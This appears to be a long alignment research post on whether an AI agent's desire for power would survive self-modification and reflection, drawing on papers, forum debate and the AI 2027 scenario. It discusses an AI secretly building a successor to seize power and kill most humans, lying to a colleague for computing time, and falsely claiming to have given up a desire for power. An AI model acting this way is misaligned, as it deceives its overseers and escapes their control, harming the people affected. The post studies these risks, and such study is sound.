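An agent that loses its desire for power will still gather power for as long as power is useful, whereas one that loses a taste for green will stop making things green. Judged by the agent's current desires, losing the desire for power is therefore a smaller loss, at least in proportion. This difference shrinks the longer the agent would have hoarded power, and it disappears by the time growth ends, because from then on the agent without the desire would hold no power. So if an agent is ever going to give up its desire for power with little loss, it will probably do so before it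 becomes powerful.

These percentages don't determine which desire an agent would defend harder, because that also depends on how strongly it holds each one. A strong desire for power could outweigh a mild taste for green even if dropping it meant losing a smaller share of what the agent wanted from it. Also, not every agent would gather so much power as a means to other ends. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help a person achieve many of their ends, but they may still not try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Such an agent would seek much less power without the desire than with it, so the desire would give it more reason to resist the change, though dropping the desire would probably also do more for its other values.

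When both the gain and the loss are small, the agent's values give it little reason to do anything about the desire, so the desire may remain. But a small inducement could be enough to make the agent take the pill.

### Giving up a goal under pressure

Thoth Hermes's green paperclip maker has such an inducement, because a stronger rival offers it a deal in exchange for rewriting itself to want blue paperclips. The rival could force the change, but persuasion would take less effort. Thoth Hermes suggested that the green paperclip maker might decide that it had really valued paperclips all along, and that blue ones weren't so bad. Another commenter replied that if it cared only about green, no compromise would tempt it. Yellow paperclips, for example, would give neither side the color it wanted.

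But an agent that cares only about green could still have a reason to accept. Suppose there is enough metal for a million paperclips, and the green paperclip maker has a 1% chance of winning if it resists. Resisting would then yield 10,000 green paperclips on average. If its rival offers to set aside 2% of the metal for green paperclips in return for the rewrite, accepting would yield 20,000. By its present values, the agent should give up its desire for green paperclips because doing so will produce more of them. Accepting therefore wouldn't show that it had never wanted green for its own sake. The choice is also consistent with the case for goal-content integrity, since an agent protects its goals only because doing so usually serves them.

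The deal is hard to enforce because once the green paperclip maker wants blue ones, it has no reason to hold its rival to the promise, and neither of them will want the 20,000 green paperclips. With these numbers, the green paperclip maker should accept only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to keep its word anyway. The rival has a similar worry, since an agent that merely agreed to make blue paperclips might go back to green once it was strong enough. The rival therefore has reason to insist that the agent change its goals as well as its behaviour.

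Rewriting the green paperclip maker gives its rival an ally, but a deal to remove an agent's desire for power for its own sake might not. The agent might still compete for resources to use for its other goals. A rival that wanted those resources would gain little from the change, so it would have little reason to offer anything for it and might demand the resources instead.

People deciding whom to trust with power would have more to gain. They may care less about whether an agent seeks power for now than about whether it will give power back, which is what the desire affects most. If they could reliably tell what the agent wanted, they might give control of a company's computers or money only to an agent that didn't want control for its own sake. An agent that loved power might then get more of it by taking the pill, so its desire for power would be a reason to take it. If they couldn't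 tell, the agent would do better to keep the desire and say that it had taken the pill.

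## Agents that make mistakes or want only limited things

An agent that can rewrite its own program could delete a desire for power whenever it chose to, but it could also lose or acquire that desire through a careless rewrite.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that makes two choices at each step. It picks an ordinary action, and it picks the program or utility function that will govern its next action. The model lets the agent make any change at any time. This overstates what real agents can do, but if an agent with that much freedom does itself no harm, one with less freedom won't either. The researchers measured harm by the agent's original utility function and compared three kinds of agent:

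| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later choices to come from | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The values it will have at the time | Its present program or a new one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present values | Its present program, even after a rewrite | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present values | Whatever program it installs | Avoids harmful changes |

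Their example of a chess-playing agent shows the difference. The agent types its moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that would let it type a command setting its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent types the command because everything will then be perfect by the values it will have. The ignorant agent expects to play equally good chess whether or not it rewrites itself, so it doesn't care whether it does and may wreck its own program by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it foresees that a version of itself content with any result would play badly.

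Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each result. They showed that every program a realistic agent later installs chooses actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first program would have chosen. Hibbard had already proved that such an agent has at least one best plan in which it never rewrites itself. The newer proof covers all its best plans, so the result holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

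Suppose training has already given each agent a terminal desire for power. The hedonistic agent will discard it along with everything else it wants, but may still seek power. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its effortless satisfaction, and power would help it survive. The ignorant agent has no more reason to keep the desire than to drop it. The realistic agent protects the desire, but no more than it protects its other values. The theorem would even allow it to save computation by deleting the desire, as long as this never made its actions worse by its original values.

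Whether an agent keeps a desire could depend more on when it acquired the desire than on what the desire is for. If designers build an agent to learn its values gradually, the realistic way of judging the future gives it a reason to stop learning, because later lessons might turn it away from what it wants now. An agent that came to want power for its own sake early in training could then keep that desire because it acquired it first.

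### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent in these proofs always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to agents that fall slightly short of this ideal. They considered four imperfections:

- *Imperfect choice.* The agent may pick an action whose expected value is up to $\epsilon$ below the best.
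- *Misalignment.* The agent's utility function differs from the correct one by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- *Ignorance.* The agent's beliefs about its environment are slightly wrong. (This is a different failing from that of the ignorant chess player, which overlooks the effects of rewriting itself.)
- *Impatience.* The agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

Only imperfect choice lets the losses grow exponentially. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, so that with a discount rate of $\gamma$ the most it can earn in total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. By step $t$, an agent that chooses imperfectly may have rewritten itself into one whose expected future value is lower by as much as

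$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, and the agent may overlook anything that counts as less than $\epsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the most it can earn is 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the loss it may overlook is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 after 22 more steps and about 1 after 44. After 66, it may overlook a loss of the full 10. A more patient agent, with $\gamma=0.99$ and the same error relative to its maximum, would take nearly 690 steps to reach that point.

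An agent that can't rewrite itself is safe from this, because the original program is still running at step 67 and its choice there is within 0.01 of the best. If the agent can rewrite itself, a different program may be running by step 67, and the original program's accuracy guarantees only that the whole plan looks good from the first step.

The other three imperfections don't compound. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function rejects any rewrite that scores lower on that function, so it is no further from the correct values at step 1,000 than at step 1. Its total loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 out of 10 in the same example.

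An accidental desire for power is an error of this kind, so the same limit on the loss applies. That limit is relative to the full range of possible rewards. In the three-state example, rewards ran from −1 to 20, and the desire for the means had to add about 1.2 per step, an error of just under 6% of the range. The agent then lost just under 6% of the range per step, well within the limit of twice the error. This was still the worst possible result in that example, because even the best policy earned very little per step.

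Tětek and colleagues give worst-case figures and don't expect every such agent to do so badly. Their agents also have no overseers who could correct them. If the agent's designers really cared as little about the distant future as the agent does, the late losses wouldn't matter to them either. But designers may build in discounting only because long-term planning takes too much computation, and in that case they would care about the losses.

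### Would drift favour power?

The theorem limits how much an agent can lose by the standard of its original values, but it doesn't predict which values the agent will end up with. An agent that loses as much as the theorem allows might pursue power very competently, or it might have damaged its program so badly that it can hardly pursue anything.

The arithmetic does suggest which desires an imperfect agent would fail to screen out. Take the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, and suppose it could acquire a desire for power that is harmless for 66 steps and then makes it hoard forever. By its original values, the agent would lose up to 10 from then on, but discounting reduces that loss to slightly less than 0.01 at the start. The agent might therefore accept the desire or, if training had already put it there, not bother to remove it. But if it had a habit of spending 5% of every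 step's earnings on green paint, it could lose up to 0.5 in total, fifty times what it could overlook. A discounting agent that makes small mistakes would thus be better at getting rid of the paint habit than the desire for power, as the argument about power predicts.

But the agent could just as easily fail to notice a desire to paint things green at step 67. And if power is already among the agent's original values, the same carelessness could make it delete its desire for power, since it would lose only the power it would have hoarded after step 66. Small mistakes can lead the agent to keep or delete such a desire, and nothing in the model makes one outcome more likely.

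Most random changes to a complicated program may make it work less well. If so, drift without correction would probably erode an agent's ability to gather power along with its other abilities. Tětek and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent that knew it was prone to mistakes might avoid rewriting itself at all. They also point out that the agent's reasoning about its own mistakes would be subject to the same mistakes.

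### A desire that saves planning

In both papers, the agents' thinking takes no time or computation. A real agent that wanted power only as a means would have to work out repeatedly whether more resources would help, which can take a lot of both. With two possible actions in each of 10 situations, there are 1,024 complete plans, and with 50 situations there are over a quadrillion. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* notes that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations, but also that control theory has efficient methods for choosing one step at a time, so an agent needn't compare every plan. Planning still takes some time and computation, and an agent that simply wanted resources could skip much of it.

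Suppose that an agent loses 2 units of value whenever it plans a decision from scratch, but planning always gives the right answer. Following a standing desire for resources takes no effort, but it leads the agent astray once in every 50 decisions, and each error loses 50 units. The average loss is 1 unit per decision, so the agent satisfies its other values better by keeping the desire. If each error loses 150 units, the average loss is 3, and the agent satisfies those values better without the desire. The two options are equally good when each error loses 100 units.

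Unlike a flawless planner, this agent can have a negative removal gain. Measured by its other values, dropping the desire loses 1 per decision in the first case and gains 1 in the second. So an agent that has to limit how much it thinks can have a reason to keep a desire for power, rather than just lacking enough reason to drop it.

This reason also favours convergent values over stranger ones. The network that learned to head for the top-right corner of its maze had a shortcut that worked only while the cheese stayed there. Resources are useful in many more situations, so a standing desire for them should mislead an agent less often when its tasks change. This is probably the best support for the argument about power from any of the cases so far.

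This argument, though, supports having a habit more than wanting power for its own sake. If the agent follows the desire only because this saves effort, it still wants resources as a means. Suppose all its errors fall among the riskiest tenth of its decisions, and it can recognize those decisions. It could plan afresh for those and follow its habit for the rest, with an average loss of 0.2, much less than if it always followed the desire. To do this, it must be willing to overrule the desire.

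The desire's advantage over planning may also disappear as the agent gains resources. If the loss from an error grows in proportion to those resources, it rises from 50 to 100 after one doubling and to 200 after two. By then the agent loses 4 per decision by relying on the desire and still loses 2 by planning. If the agent also became better at planning, the desire would stop being worth keeping even sooner. An agent that reviewed the desire regularly would therefore tend to drop it as the agent became powerful. But it may not review the desire, because the desire saves effort by letting the agent avoid thinking about whether resources are useful.

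### New goals as new employees

Richard Ngo defends a closely related view in a short post about terminal goals. He compares an agent's values to genes. Plants seldom lose their genes for chlorophyll because many genes that evolved later depend on them. Ngo thinks human values work in a similar way. People start with a few values and develop strategies for serving them. Those strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. On this view, an agent might keep a desire for power because too much else relies on it, even if dropping it at the start would have disrupted little.

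A commenter objected that a new goal can only harm the goals an agent already has, since it competes with them. Ngo replied that this is no truer than saying that a new employee can only harm a company's existing employees. He assumed that an agent can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The commenter responded that hiring may be worthwhile if there is no other way to get the work done, but asked why larger problems should require new goals when, in many small problems, a planner can compute what to do directly from its original goal.

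The planning example suggests that larger problems may not require new goals but may take less effort to solve with them. Whether the saved effort is worthwhile depends on how often the new goal leads the agent to make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

Another commenter extended the comparison with a company. An agent usually drops a subgoal that has stopped helping, as a company dismisses an employee, but some subgoals are hard to drop. Leaders can lose control to the people they hired, and original goals can weaken or be displaced by newer ones. The commenter also asked whether a company's leaders should press a button that would prevent such drift without any downside, so that everything the company gained would eventually go to its original purposes. Judged by those purposes, they seem to have no reason not to. The button is equivalent to effortless planning and perfect self-control,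 and an agent with both would have no use for a terminal desire for power. An agent without them might reasonably accept the desire and later be unable to get rid of it.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* helps explain why such a subgoal could do harm. Someone who wants cocoa powder to bake a cake will try not to smash the eggs or spill the milk while getting it, because they need those too. Unlike a terminal goal, an instrumental goal comes with implicit limits of this kind. If an agent terminalizes its desire for resources, the desire no longer includes concern for what the resources were for. The agent's other values then have to supply the limits, and it has to stop and think about them, so it saves less by terminalizing.

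### Aims that need little power

A standing desire for resources saves effort only if resources are usually worth having, and for an agent with limited aims they often aren't. Suppose acting on the desire is a mistake in 40 of every 50 decisions, and each mistake loses such an agent only 5 units of value. The average loss is 4 units per decision, twice what the agent would lose by planning afresh each time.

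The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three sets of prerequisites for an AI system to seek power as a means, in ways its developers didn't intend. The first is *agency*, which requires the system to make plans, act on them consistently and consider plans that involve seeking power. The second is *motivation*, which requires it to care about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to both gain power and use it. The third is *incentives*, which must make seeking power the better choice overall. This depends on how satisfied the system would be if it didn't seek power, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed and how much it dislikes failing.

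An agent with short-term aims may fail to meet the second condition. Carlsmith's example is a system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but there may be no time to break into the machines that could supply it. In a similar case, suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the system and its chance of finishing is 90%. Extra computers would raise that chance to 95%, but the effort of getting them would subtract 2. The computers would add only 0.5 in expected value, so the system does better without them. If a terminal desire made having the computers worth another 3, the system would get them, and it would do 1.5 worse by its other values on the first task. If it could use the same computers for a hundred such tasks, they would add 50, and it would want them even without the terminal desire.

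An agent whose aims are easily satisfied has less incentive to seek power. For example, an agent might have a single aim, worth 1 to it, and a 99% chance of achieving that aim with its present resources. A bid for more power would have a 90% chance of succeeding and making the aim certain, but if it failed, the agent would end up with nothing. The agent would decline, because the bid would lower its chance of achieving the aim from 99% to 90%. If it also wanted power for its own sake, and valued success at an extra 0.2, the bid would be worth $0.9\times1.2=1.08$, more than the 0.99 it could expect otherwise, so it would go ahead. That would reduce the expected value of its original aim by 0.09. An agent that could achieve ten times as much with the extra power would make the bid whether or not it wanted power for its own sake.

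So a terminal desire for power conflicts with limited aims early on. In the earlier examples, the conflict appeared only after the agent had gained power. An agent with limited aims can notice the conflict as soon as it considers taking more power than it needs, even if it looks only for present conflicts. Reflection should therefore remove the desire more readily from this agent than from an ambitious one.

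There are two exceptions. The first is when power is easy to get, because the conflict depends on its being hard to get. If the bid for power had a 99.9% chance of success, it would serve the agent's original aim slightly better than staying put, so the agent would make it even if it didn't want power for its own sake. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system wouldn't have to worry much about failing and could probably find a route it didn't mind taking, so even a slight use for the power would be reason enough to take over.

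The other exception is when the agent's aims are completely satisfied and further growth involves no effort or risk. Suppose an agent needs 20 units of resources. After five doublings it has 32, so it can spend 20 and let the other 12 grow. Judged by its other values, stopping there and growing without limit are equally good, so its removal gain is zero and those values give it no reason to drop its desire for more. But whether the agent stops matters a great deal to anyone else who needs those resources.

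*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying some of the unintended desires an AI system might have. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, though it isn't an especially moral motive. Almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat, and most societies try to ensure that people don't have to. An AI system with easily satisfied desires may be safe while its developers meet them, but less safe if escaping the developers' control is the best way to satisfy them. Satisfying the desire could work for an agent that wanted a small, fixed amount of control over something, but not for one that would always want more power.

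A desire of that second kind also means that the agent's aims are no longer limited. Carlsmith's motivational prerequisite includes enough time to use the power, because the system wants power as a means. An agent that wants power for its own sake needs only enough time to get it. A single unlimited value could have a similar effect. Carlsmith's example is a system that interprets being harmless as minimizing harm even in the distant future. Even if its other aims were all modest, more power would always be of some use for minimizing harm, so its desire for power would no longer look like an obvious mistake.

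## Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario: competing values and a shared interest in power

An agent can have competing values and still find that more power would help with most of them. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published as a forecast in April 2025, describes such an agent in detail, called Agent-4. It is an AI system that does most of the research at OpenBrain, an invented American company.

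### A tangle of drives and a successor with one goal

Agent-4's drives come from its training. Its predecessor, Agent-3, at first acquires information and resources to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Working out each time how they serve that goal takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes this reasoning, and Agent-3 pursues them without it. Further training gives Agent-4 drives to write code that works and to budget its computing power, along with less explicit drives such as "gain knowledge" and "gain power". So Agent-4 wants power for its own sake to some degree, but only as one drive among many.

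In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it can't be trusted. Agent-4 secretly sets out to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company. To do that, it has to specify what it wants, but it doesn't know. According to AI 2027, it has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and can't tell which of its preferences are real goals and which are strategies or urges it wouldn't endorse. It therefore "decides to punt on most of these questions" and builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". Agent-5 will gather power and resources and eliminate threats so that Agent-4 can grow and flourish in whatever ways it wants.

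AI 2027 warns readers in a footnote not to confuse the two systems' goals. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 this goal because it expects that doing so will help it achieve its own complicated goals, about which it still has a lot of "soul-searching" to do. But in the story, Agent-4 also creates Agent-5 by untangling its own circuits into something sensible and rational. Agent-4 has put off deciding which of its conflicting drives to keep, and it is hard to see how it could simplify them without making that decision.

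In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland gave a slightly different summary of the plot, in which the AI reflects on its competing drives and adopts convergent goals as its top goal. This is closer to the story's description of Agent-5 than of Agent-4. He recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

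Forecasts of when something like Agent-4 might exist have changed more than once, though the changes don't affect what it would want. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI this capable, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed their median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised this to 75%. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that automated researchers able to replace the best human ones would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

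### How values that disagree can favour the same plan

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and three drives that compete for them: to run physics experiments, to improve its code and to impress its evaluators. If the agent uses everything on physics, nothing is left for the other two drives. If it first increases its resources tenfold and then divides them equally, it has about 333 units for each drive, more than three times the most it could use on any one of them today.

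The agent can start gathering resources before it settles which of its drives matters most. If it had three drives and doubled its resources from 100 units to 200, an equal split would give each drive about 67 units. That is less than the 100 a drive would get from having everything now, but twice what it would get from an equal split now. Gathering first is therefore a good compromise whenever growth is possible. If resources grow by a factor larger than the number of drives, each drive ends up with more than it would get from having everything now.

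The compromise depends on how the agent will divide the resources later. Agent-4 suspects that some of its preferences are only urges it wouldn't endorse. If it later discarded its drive to impress evaluators, none of the gathered resources would go toward that drive, which would have been better served by a third of the resources today. Future power also can't satisfy drives to act immediately, such as Agent-4's impulse to start coding whenever someone gives it a problem.

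While the agent is gathering power, wanting it for its own sake leads to the same plan as the agent's other drives. As in the example of the ten doublings, this desire causes no conflict until the agent has to decide what the power is for.

### Postponing a choice or wanting power

Agent-4's plan mostly postpones a choice. It wants Agent-5 to gather power because the power will be useful whatever Agent-4 turns out to want. The ending fits this reading, since Agent-4's drives eventually determine how the power is used. By 2035, laboratories, data centers and particle colliders cover the Earth, along with human-like creatures who sit in offices and approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

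By then the AIs have killed almost all the actual humans. A reader objected that this looks like a mistake by Agent-4's own standards, since it could have had its admiring audience more easily by disempowering people and leaving them alive. An agent that doesn't yet know what it values also has a general reason not to destroy things it can't replace. The scenario is partly consistent with this, because the robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival. One author replied that Agent-4 might quite plausibly care enough about people to keep nearly all of them alive. In the interview, Lifland put the probability that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%.

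Agent-4 has put off deciding what it wants, and building a successor, Agent-5, could turn that delay into a lasting desire for power. Agent-4 can stop gathering power once it works out what it wants, because it has other drives to weigh against gathering more. Agent-5 has only one goal. If it sets that goal aside to calculate the removal gain, it has no other values that could benefit, so $U_{-k}$ is zero whatever it does. This kind of reflection can't give an agent with a single value a reason to drop it.

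If Agent-5's goal still refers to what Agent-4 wants, Agent-5 should hand over the power when Agent-4 has finished reflecting on its values. But while the job consists only of gathering power, a system that wants power for Agent-4's sake will behave like one that simply wants power, so testing them on that job won't distinguish them. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that Agent-4's and Agent-5's convergent goals would differ, because Agent-5 could serve its own by taking over from Agent-4.

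The forum writer Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would take this risk so readily. The story gives Agent-4 about a month to work out how to align Agent-5 with its own goals. Gatlen's intuitive guess is that it would have a 7.4% chance of succeeding and a 21.3% chance of believing it had succeeded. The reasoning behind these guesses is sound. An agent that wants to keep its options open has a strong reason not to create something more powerful than itself that might close them. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to delay its successor for as long as competition from other developers allows.

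### Merging several values into one

Agent-4 keeps its drives separate while it postpones its choice. Another agent might merge them through value systematization. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes this process as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, meaning the preservation of one's existing values and goals. Utilitarians give up many ordinary moral intuitions for a simple theory, while someone whose childhood wish to win games grows into a wish for large-scale achievement gives up much less.

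Ngo lists some ways an AI system's early values might merge:

| Early values | Possible merged value |
|---|---|
| Curiosity, gaining access to more tools, stockpiling resources | "Gaining power over the world" |
| Developing emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
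| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in an idealized setting |

The first two would make an AI system more dangerous, while Ngo describes the last two as helpful. So whether systematization favours power depends on which values the agent starts with. But Ngo expects convergent goals to play the largest part, because training probably rewards curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling in many tasks.

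A commenter asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead. The commenter thought W might be a useful shorthand for quick decisions, but that the agent would keep checking it against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that it is often unclear what to do when separate values conflict, or even what those values mean. Someone with a rule against lying, for example, may have no settled view of what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle such cases, and a capable agent would probably want to fix parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Another commenter wondered why the agent wouldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people often do.

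Merging the three values into a desire for power is a poor fit by the standard of conservatism. Tools and stockpiles are kinds of power, but curiosity isn't. A curious agent might want to know how many moons a distant planet has, while an agent that wanted only power would lose interest unless the answer was useful. Power does help to satisfy curiosity, as it does the other two values. An agent that noticed the difference could keep all three values and treat power as a means to each. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because their networks have more capacity than human brains and need simplicity less.

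Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose an AI system learns to value resources in general, and its developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If a desire for money is simpler to represent, training may replace the broader desire with it. A desire for power could similarly narrow to a desire for one kind of power, which might do little to serve the agent's other values if its circumstances changed.

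Concretization can also discard a value. After an agent has merged most of its values into one, any leftover value adds disproportionate complexity, so dropping it is an easy way to simplify further. Honesty might be left over if curiosity, tools and stockpiling merge first, while the desire for power might be left over if honesty, kindness and fairness first merge into benevolence. Two agents that started with the same values could therefore end up with opposite ones if they simplified them in a different order.

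### The case that other values would reject power

The argument that a desire for power survives reflection depends on power seldom conflicting with an agent's other values. That may be true of curiosity or a love of green, but it is much less plausible for honesty, loyalty, fairness and rules against seizing control. Many ways of gaining power involve misleading someone, breaking a promise, taking more than a fair share or escaping someone's oversight. These values would therefore conflict with an agent's desire for power during ordinary work, long before it had a chance to take over the world.

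These conflicts are also easy to notice. An agent that is about to lie to someone for the sake of influence usually knows it, and each such occasion gives it another reason to ask whether it should want influence so much. An agent that prefers green machines to grey ones has to calculate how much the paint slows its growth, and it might never question the preference. By this reasoning, a desire for power should be one of the first accidental values an agent drops.

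Theorems about how many goals power serves don't refute this reply, because they are about goals that rank outcomes, while honesty and loyalty also restrict how an agent may bring outcomes about. An agent needs very little power to avoid lying, and gaining more power often gives it more occasions to lie. Ngo also expects that early AI systems would be unlikely to turn on people suddenly, because that would conflict with many of their learned values.

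A commenter on Ngo's post described how such a conflict might end, using the example of a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He never does it because he would always lose more money and power than the thrill is worth. He may as well condition himself to lose the urge, since it only wastes his attention. The desire for power survives in this example, but the same reasoning would apply to an honest and loyal agent if those values always outweighed its desire for power.

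However, repeated conflict can wear down the values that oppose power. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. In AI 2027, Agent-3 comes to think during training that a convenient turn of phrase isn't really dishonest, and that it can be helpful, harmless and honest overall while still lying when a task requires it. The argument from competing values shows that an agent would often have to choose between honesty and power, but not which it would give up.

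### Deceiving a colleague

Suppose an AI agent and a colleague share limited computing time. If the agent falsely tells the colleague that a promising experiment has failed, the colleague will give up their share, and the agent will gain influence over the project. Asking openly won't work, because the colleague needs the time too. The agent values the influence at 5 for its research, and it values not telling the lie at 6.

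An agent that weighs these values scores lying at −1 and tells the truth. If it also wants influence for its own sake, and this adds 2, the total becomes +1 and it lies. The lie leaves its other values worse off by 1, so the removal gain of its desire for power at this decision is 1. An agent that reflected on the episode would have a reason to drop the desire.

But honesty gives the agent a reason to drop its desire for power only when the values are closely matched. Honesty must count for more than 5 and less than 7, the range in which the desire changes the decision. If honesty counted 8, the agent would tell the truth even with the desire, and if it counted 4, the agent would lie even without it. The removal gain would be zero in both cases.

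Another agent might first rule out every option that involves deceiving someone, and only then weigh the rest. This agent tells the truth whether the influence is worth 5 or 500. This rule protects the colleague far better than weighing does, but it also prevents the desire for power from doing the damage that would give the agent a reason to drop it. The desire might therefore last longer in an agent with firm principles, although it would be less dangerous. An agent whose principles also condemned wanting control over others would have a more direct reason to reject the desire.

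Honesty conflicts reliably with power only if the agent treats honesty as a limit on its own conduct. Another commenter on Ngo's post noted that someone with a principle against lying won't tell one lie for a 10% chance of preventing 20 others. An agent that wanted as few lies as possible would tell the lie, because doing so would prevent two others on average. That agent would also have a use for power, because a powerful agent can prevent more lies.

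An agent has to interpret even a firm principle. Ngo notes that people with strict moral rules may approve of pulling a lever that kills one person to save several, but not of pushing someone to their death to save them, even though they see no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands. The agent that wants computing time might decide that leaving out a successful result isn't deception, and a desire for influence gives it a motive to read the rule that way.

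### Language-model agents that reconsider their goals

All this assumes that an AI agent would examine its own values. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, argued in 2025 that agents built from language models probably would. He imagines "SuperClaude", a future version of the AI model Claude that can work on long tasks and remember some of its conclusions. Its training has made it behave well, and it has no hidden plans.

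To do complicated work, SuperClaude has to reason about subgoals and ask what larger goal each one serves, and there is no clear point at which it should stop asking. It may wonder why it follows a user's instructions at all. Its training gives it no precise answer, because its goals exist only implicitly in the network. It may then test possible answers on imaginary cases, including some very unlike its training, such as what a value would require if it ran the world. Values that produced good behaviour in ordinary cases could have unexpected implications in such unfamiliar cases.

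Herd adds that an agent that understood its goals were competing for its time would have a reason to rank them and to stop its future self from changing the ranking. Herd once hoped this would lock in good goals, but now thinks an agent would probably first examine which goals really matter, and so might lock in whatever it concluded. An agent that did this halfway through that examination could lock in gathering power, which was only meant to keep its options open. That last step is an inference. Herd doesn't specifically predict that such agents would settle on power, and considers their conclusions very hard to predict.

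In the discussion, a commenter objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have put so much computation into training language models to follow instructions that this tendency may be just as hard for a model to reason away. Herd replied that hunger strikers adopt a new goal and hold to it against their original drives, sometimes until they die. Herd also conceded that it was often more accurate to speak of "re-interpreting" a goal than of changing it.

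If a desire for power is like thirst, an agent could decide against it and still have it, but could also refuse to act on it, as a hunger striker refuses to eat. What the agent does about the desire matters more to other people than whether the desire has gone.

There is little evidence about what actual models would do. Herd found no experiments that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals, and had one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1. The model could follow most of the reasoning but needed a lot of prompting to go deep. With little prompting, it also expressed an interest in preventing its goals from shifting.

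### Which conflicts come first

If an agent does review its values, whether it drops its desire for power depends partly on how often that desire conflicts with its other values. Suppose the effort and risk of removing a desire amount to a loss of 50, and the agent that lies to its colleague loses 1 each time. It would keep its desire for power if it expected ten such choices and drop it if it expected two hundred. The argument that competing values would lead an agent to drop the desire is therefore most convincing for agents that work closely with people and often face small temptations.

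The order in which the agent meets these temptations matters too. Suppose the influence it could gain by lying is worth 2.5 in its first job, 5 in its second and 10 in its third, and honesty is always worth 6. In the first job, it tells the truth despite its desire for power. In the second, it lies because of that desire. In the third, it would lie even without the desire, for the sake of its research. It has a reason to drop the desire only in the second job. An agent promoted straight from the first job to the third would never find that its desire for power had changed what it did.

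Dropping the desire doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay honest. In the second job, an agent without a desire for power tells the truth and gives up influence worth 5 to its research. If it keeps reviewing its values by removal gain alone, it will find that honesty now sets back its other values five times as much as the desire for power did. It would then drop its honesty and deceive the colleague after all, even though it no longer wants power for its own sake.

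## Agents trained to accept correction

An agent that reviews its own values may discard the wrong ones. The agent with the colleague, for example, would do this if it dropped its honesty. Developers could instead train an agent to be corrigible, so that people can inspect its values and change the ones they object to.

### How a roughly corrigible agent might improve

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. In his sense, a corrigible agent lets its overseers shut it off, helps them find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about its behavior, and helps them acquire and keep control of resources.

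Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If training gives an agent a slightly distorted version of what its overseers want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share its *overseers'* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it can tell that the overseers would want the approximation to improve, so it helps them look for its mistakes.

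Suppose training gets 16% of an agent's preferences wrong. If the agent and its overseers fix half of the remaining errors in each generation, only 1% are wrong after four generations. If the agent instead copies its preferences unchanged each time, 16% are still wrong. Christiano concluded that a broad "basin of attraction" surrounds the acceptable outcomes, so developers don't have to hit a narrow target.

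Unlike most agents, an agent trained to accept correction wouldn't protect its present goals. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an unusual exception, but Christiano expects powerful AI systems to typically have such preferences. He expects them to act on what their overseers want, and expects their overseers to want them to accept changes.

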